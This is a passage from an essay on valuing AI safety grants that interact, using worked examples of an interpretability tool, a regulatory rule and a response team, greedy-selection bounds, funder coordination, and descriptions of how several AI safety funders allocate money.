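Using the same draws with and without the grant also reduces noise. A cruder program might simulate 10,000 futures with T and a separate 10,000 without it, then count the catastrophes in each. Its estimate of the difference would have a standard error of about half a percentage point, or 5,000 microdooms, which is tolerable for T but far too large for a grant that averts 50 microdooms. If the program compares the two risks within each run, the difference is exactly zero wherever the grant changes nothing, and the noise shrinks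 with the size of the grant's effect.

The first step matters most, because separate draws give the wrong average however many runs the program makes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that interpretability can find dangers in the most capable systems at all. If it can, T works, and legislators who have seen other teams' results adopt R with 60% probability. If it can't, T does nothing and legislators never adopt R. The overall chance of the rule is still 30%, but T is now worth

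0.5 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9) = 3.1 points

If a program made one random draw for the tool and another for the rule to determine whether interpretability can work, it would treat the two as unrelated. It would report 0.5 × 4.1, or about 2.1 points, which is a third too low. Separate draws make the answer too high for substitutes that share a weakness, such as two monitors that both miss systems that hide well.

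The evaluator should report the assumed partners next to the result.

| What the evaluator assumes | Decision value of T |
|---|---|
| No rule | 2 points |
| 30% chance of the rule | 4.1 points |
| 30% chance, which the grant raises to 50% | 5.7 points |
| Rule certain | 9 points |
| 30% chance of the rule, and containment certain | 2.05 points |

If a committee blocks the bill next month, a reader who has the whole table can switch to the first row, but one who has only "4.1 points" can't correct the figure and may keep using it for years.

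### Two grants out of three

Suppose T, R and D cost the same, nobody else will fund any of them, and a funder has money for two. A natural method is to pick the best project, then the one that adds most to it. D alone lowers the risk most, by 4 percentage points to 16%. Adding T would lower it to 14.4%, and adding R instead would lower it to 15.2%, so the funder adds T.

| Pair | Remaining risk | Joint effect |
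|---|---|---|
| D and T | 14.4% | 5.6 points |
| D and R | 15.2% | 4.8 points |
| T and R | 10% | 10 points |

The funder ends up with 5.6 points when the same money could have bought 10. Every figure the funder used was correct, so better estimates of each project would not have helped. The method fails because the funder never evaluates T and R together.

The comparison assumes that a grant for R buys the rule, but a real grant would pay for a campaign that might fail. If the campaign succeeds with probability q, T and R together are worth 2 + 8 × q points, which exceeds 5.6 only if q is above 45%. With a 30% chance of success, the pair is worth 4.4 points, and D and T are the better choice.

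Complements can also go unfunded because two funders each judge only one of them. Many funders set a bar, the least that a grant must achieve for its cost, based on what the money could do elsewhere. Suppose the bar is 3 points per grant, and a grant for R again buys the rule for certain. One funder values T alone at 2 points and declines, while the other values R alone at 1 point and also declines. Together, the two projects would achieve 10 points, an average of 5 each. The next table shows the joint effect minus 3 points for each grant made.

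| | R's funder pays | R's funder declines |
|---|---|---|
| T's funder pays | +4 | −1 |
| T's funder declines | −2 | 0 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each funder does best by paying if the other pays and by declining if the other declines, so both paying and both declining are stable outcomes. T clears the bar if its funder thinks R has at least a one-in-seven chance of existing, and R clears it if its funder thinks T has at least a two-in-seven chance. Both funders would pay if they held these modest expectations of each other. If each expects the other to decline, neither pays, and both expectations turn out to be correct.

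### When picking the best next project is safe

With substitutes, the same method has a guaranteed minimum. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that picking the best next project, k times in a row, achieves at least

1 − (1 − 1/k)<sup>k</sup>

of what the best possible set of k projects would achieve. That is 75% for two picks, 67% for five and 65% for ten, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

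The proof uses the gap between the joint effect of the projects picked so far and that of the best set of k projects. Adding every member of the best set to the projects already picked would at least close this gap, provided extra projects never do harm. If the projects are substitutes, the gains from adding each member alone sum to at least the gain from adding them all together. At least one member would therefore close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the best next project does at least as well. So each pick leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k picks leave at most (1 − 1/k)<sup>k</sup> of the original gap.

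The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The joint effect is submodular, so no project adds more as the set grows.
- Adding a project never increases the risk.
- The projects cost the same, so that the budget is a limit on their number.
- The funder knows what each project would add to those already picked.

Choosing projects by risk reduction per dollar can be a mistake when their costs differ. Suppose a funder has $10 million. One project costs $1 million and removes half a point of risk, and another costs $10 million and removes 4 points. A funder who always buys the most reduction per dollar takes the first and can no longer afford the second.

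For example, one project might prevent 4 points of accidents and another 4 points of misuse, with no overlap. A third, more general project prevents 4.2 points, half from the accidents that the first would have stopped and half from the misuse that the second would have stopped. The general project is the best first pick, and either of the others then adds 1.9, for a total of 6.1 points. The two specialised projects together would have prevented 8, so the method achieves 76% of the optimum, just above the 75% that it guarantees for two picks.

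With T, R and D, the method achieved only 56%, because T adds more once R exists, which violates the first condition. For complements, the method has no guaranteed minimum. If T and R removed 10 points together but nothing alone, and D removed a hundredth of a point, the method would pick D and one of the other two, and so miss the 10 points.

The last condition requires the funder to re-estimate the value of the remaining projects after each pick. Ranking them once and buying from the top is worse. With the two monitors and the computing cap described earlier, a funder who ranks once buys both monitors and gets 11.8 points. A funder who re-estimates after buying the first monitor buys the cap next and gets 13.

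### Lumpy benefits

If a funder watched T for a few years while the rule was not in place, they would see few developers using it and might conclude that more money for it would also achieve little. The philosophers Côté and Steuwer think that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donated money and time, often reason this way. They say that the movement's evaluators of global poverty charities divide past benefits by past costs, or compare the latest change in benefits with the latest change in costs, and then expect the next dollar to achieve about as much as the last one. Côté and Steuwer call this "myopic marginalism".

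Judging the next contribution by what the last one achieved works for bednets, since providing one net is not very different from providing the next. It fails when benefits are lumpy, meaning that each addition achieves little until one of them completes something large. In the simplest example, a farmer wants to clear her field of lumps of hardened magma that two people can move but one cannot. If she saw that the first worker moved nothing and inferred that a second would also move nothing, she would never hire anybody.

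Their main example is female genital mutilation. In some communities men refuse to marry women who have not undergone it, so a family that refuses alone spares its daughter the injury but ruins her marriage prospects. The penalty shrinks as more families refuse, and once n families have refused, it disappears and the rest have reason to stop. Footbinding in China lasted for a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. A charity that persuades the first n − 1 families may leave them worse off, and the whole benefit comes when the nth family refuses.

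Côté and Steuwer say that the Shapley value would in principle measure such a charity's contribution, but that calculating it requires knowing n. Past campaigns are a poor guide to n, which may vary with local religion and custom. Only China practised footbinding, so nobody could have learned its tipping point from an earlier case.

Expected value partly answers this. Suppose a custom would end once n of a community's 1,000 families refused, ending it is worth 1,000 units, and n is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. Each family that a charity persuades then has a one-in-1,000 chance of being decisive, so persuading it is worth one unit on average. If the charity has persuaded 300 families and the custom continues, n must be between 301 and 1,000, so persuading the next family is worth 1,000/700, or about 1.4 units, on average. A myopic evaluator would see no benefit from the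 first 300 families and predict none from the next. The mistake is extrapolating from past results. It is still right to ask what one more family would add, as long as the evaluator averages over where the tipping point may be.

That answer assumes every value of n is equally likely, and Côté and Steuwer would say that knowing only the range is not enough to justify this. The value of a donation also depends on how many families the campaign can reach. If n is above 800 and the charity's money will run out at 500 families, reaching one more family is worth nothing unless another donor continues the work. A donor to such a campaign therefore has to predict what other donors will do, just as T's funder has to predict what legislators will do.

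Côté and Steuwer also consider the reply that donors should ignore projects whose effects nobody can measure. In support of this view, they cite research finding that up to 75% of the social programmes tested had no measurable benefit. They respond that a low score means little if the test would give nearly every lumpy project a low score, whether or not it was good. This is correct, but it only removes a reason to think badly of such projects. A donor still needs a positive reason to expect that a particular campaign will reach its tipping point.

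A donor might also prefer well-understood benefits to uncertain ones that could be larger. Côté and Steuwer consider this preference reasonable but not required. They add that if every donor always followed it, health and income would always take priority over justice and liberty, which are harder to measure. That part of their argument applies poorly to existential risk, because the tool, the rule and the response team all aim to lower the same probability.

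They conclude that donors may reasonably support either kind of charity, and that effective altruism gives less specific guidance than its supporters claim. They are criticizing evaluations of work on global poverty, where evaluators can extrapolate from trials and accounts. Funders of AI safety have hardly any measurements of how much past work reduced risk, so they are less likely to trust a past rate too much. They are probably more likely to make the opposite mistake and believe that a tipping point is near because they find a story about it persuasive.

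Some of Côté and Steuwer's practical advice does apply here. They cite laboratory experiments which suggest that harmful customs end sooner when polls publicize how many people want change, when information spreads quickly, and when someone compensates the first people to break with the custom. The funders of T and R are in the same position as families who would all like to abandon such a custom. Each funder could announce what it would pay for if the other paid too, or a third donor could cover the loss of whichever funder acts first.

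### What funders say they do

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds, funded mainly by the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, using a method called the S-process (S stands for "simulation"). The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a round in which twelve recommenders assessed the applications. For each application, a recommender specified a marginal utility function, a curve showing how valuable the next dollar to that application would be. The recommenders adjusted their curves as they talked with one another, and Tallinn specified how far he wanted to defer to each of them. Software then simulated many ways of delegating the money. The round and related advance grants totalled $19.86 million.

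The curves account for diminishing returns within a project, which a single score per grant would not. But each curve covers one application, and the announcement describes no way to make T's curve depend on how much money R receives. In at least one version of the software, the curves also could not rise. To enter a project that is useless at $50,000 and excellent at $100,000, a recommender therefore had to spread the benefit evenly over the whole sum and hope the project received all of it.

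Recommenders can still adjust their scores for projects that are worth more together. A recommender who enters T at 2 points and R at 1 will probably see the money go elsewhere. If the recommenders agree in a meeting that the two belong together, they can enter each at 5, which sums to the correct 10. But if they fund only one of the two, the 5 is wrong. The S-process therefore scores applications individually and leaves recommenders to deal with interactions in conversation.

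The process also favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes moderately. This probably helps complementary projects, because one person who sees how two projects fit together can back both. It also gives more influence to whoever is most optimistic about the fit.

A single grant can combine several recommendations. In 2024 the twelve recommenders were divided into a main track, a group concerned with freedom and a group concerned with fairness. A fourth source of recommendations was a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's curves. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for example, received recommendations totalling $1,083,000, of which $1,037,000 came from the main track and the rest from the other three sources. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes much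 the same arrangement.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. Recommenders in all three tracks would see every eligible application in the main round, so the same person could consider both a tool and a campaign for a rule. Separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement would have their own recommenders. The fund also offers matching pledges, which add to outside donations at a set rate, such as two dollars for one, up to a limit. Because these pledges depend on other donations to the same organisation, they would help a tool find a second donor but would not make its funding conditional on a partner project, such as the rule.

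The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says it relies on its recommenders' judgement and does not generally track what grantees do after a grant. Without that information, it would be hard to learn whether the partners that recommenders were counting on ever arrived.

EA Funds, which pools money from many donors, publishes more about its strategy than about how it scores grants. In August 2026 it launched the Transformative AI Fund to replace the Long-Term Future Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. One of its managers guessed in 2023 that its evaluators wrote out explicit calculations for only 5% to 20% of grants. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says the charity had not yet evaluated the new fund.

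EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes a new fund for people and organisations that are starting something, with typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. At this size "funding is often all-or-nothing", since a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot runs. The fund therefore expects a single project's benefits to rise in jumps as funding increases. In its launch post, EA Funds also argues that early and late funding depend on each other. It expects far more money to reach the field soon, and says a large grant to an established organisation requires somebody to have made the small grant that got it started. If so, early and late grants are complements, and a small grant's value depends on whether the later money arrives.

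EA Funds expects most of these grants to achieve little and a few to do enough good to justify the rest. It also says that a fund that sees thousands of applications can coordinate with other funders, notice gaps and invite proposals to fill them. Noticing gaps matters when projects are complements, since a fund that only waits for applications may receive ten proposals for tools and none for the rule that would make developers use them. But the fund also values open applications, because they bring in ideas it would not have thought to request. It gives no formula for how a gap or a partner project should change a grant's score. It has promised quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026, in which it will explain why it chose some of its grants.

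Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has justified a funding increase partly by its effect on later donors. According to EA Funds, it added $825 million to the $175 million it had already committed for 2026 to programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends, partly to "create scalable opportunities for future donors". Part of such a grant's value depends on what others do next, as with a tool that makes a rule more likely. Coefficient Giving called the increase a bet, since the later money is far from guaranteed. The increase does not fund AI safety, so it is weak evidence of how Coefficient Giving compares two AI safety grants.

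These accounts describe coordination through meetings, matching and contact between funders, but none describes scoring a group of separate projects by their combined effect.

### What the remedies cost

A funder can save a lot of time by asking each applicant what else must exist for the project to succeed and who is working on it, then estimating joint effects only for the partners they name. A round with 100 applications contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Even at one hour per pair, assessing the pairs alone would take about two and a half years of full-time work.

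Even that is worth doing only if the answer could change the decision. If the bar is 3 points and the rule has a 30% chance of passing, T is worth 4.1 points on average, so funding it gains 1.1 points over spending the money elsewhere. If the funder could learn beforehand whether the rule would pass, it would fund T only in that case and gain 0.3 × (9 − 3), or 1.8 points on average, so the information is worth 0.7 points. With a bar of 1 point, the information would be worth nothing, because T clears that bar even without the rule.

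Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI safety, tells new grantmakers in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) that most value comes from finding or creating projects many times better than their bar, not from sorting those near it. Complements can be one source of such projects. T is below the bar without the rule and three times the bar with it, so a funder who knows that a rule is about to pass may find an excellent grant among proposals that looked mediocre a year earlier.

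Under a conditional grant, the funder promises to pay for T only if legislators adopt R, so it can wait to see whether they do. If waiting did no harm, the promise would be worth the same 1.8 points. But a tool takes time to build, and a team may not stay together with only a promise of funding. If the delay would reduce T's effect by more than about a quarter, the funder should pay now. It should also pay now if having a working tool would raise the chance that legislators adopt R to 50%. T would then be worth 5.7 points, which is 2.7 above the bar, and a promised tool may persuade legislators less than a working one.

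A compromise is to pay a tenth of the money now, to keep the team together, and the rest if the rule passes. If this avoids the delay, it is worth about 1.6 points above the bar. The condition has to be specific, because "if inspection becomes mandatory" could lead to an argument over whether a voluntary code or a requirement for outside audits counts.

Matching conditions solve the problem for the two funders who each decline to go first. Each signs an agreement to pay if the other does, so neither risks paying alone and both get the joint effect of 10 points. This works less well when a grant's partner is a law rather than another grant, because legislators can't sign such an agreement.

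With T, R and D, a funder can avoid the mistake by comparing whole portfolios, since there are only three pairs. With 20 projects and money for five, there are 15,504 portfolios, too many to compare one by one. The funder can instead ask a few people to propose one complete portfolio each, and have somebody else estimate the joint effect of the projects in each one. Elga and colleagues recommended a similar format for dividing money among risks, but did not test it. The best portfolio may well be one that nobody proposed. But the funder can also include the portfolio built by repeatedly picking the best next project, and so should do no worse than that method if the estimates are sound.

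All these remedies make it easier to justify a weak project by inventing a synergy. Every applicant can claim that other projects need theirs to succeed, and an evaluator who searches thousands of pairs will find large apparent interactions by chance. Suppose none of the 4,950 pairs interacts, but each estimated interaction has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The largest estimate would be about 3.7 points, which would give a worthless pair more than half the points it needs to meet a combined bar of 6.

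One safeguard is to require evaluators to estimate the risk in all four cases: neither project, each alone, and both. An evaluator who writes "20%, 18%, 19%, 10%" has to explain why the last figure is so low. For T and R, a critic can check the explanation, which depends on how many developers would use the tool voluntarily and how much it finds when they do. A claim that two projects "reinforce each other" should be given little weight without such a mechanism. Estimating all four cases also prevents double counting. If a funder credits the whole interaction to T, valuing T at 9 points, R can add only the 1 point it achieves alone.

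Evaluators can also discount an interaction by how likely they think it is to be real. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the interaction adds 7 points and a 50% chance that there is no interaction. With a 30% chance of the rule, T is then worth 2 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 7, or 3.05 points, instead of 4.1. That barely clears the bar of 3, so a slightly more sceptical evaluator would turn the tool down.
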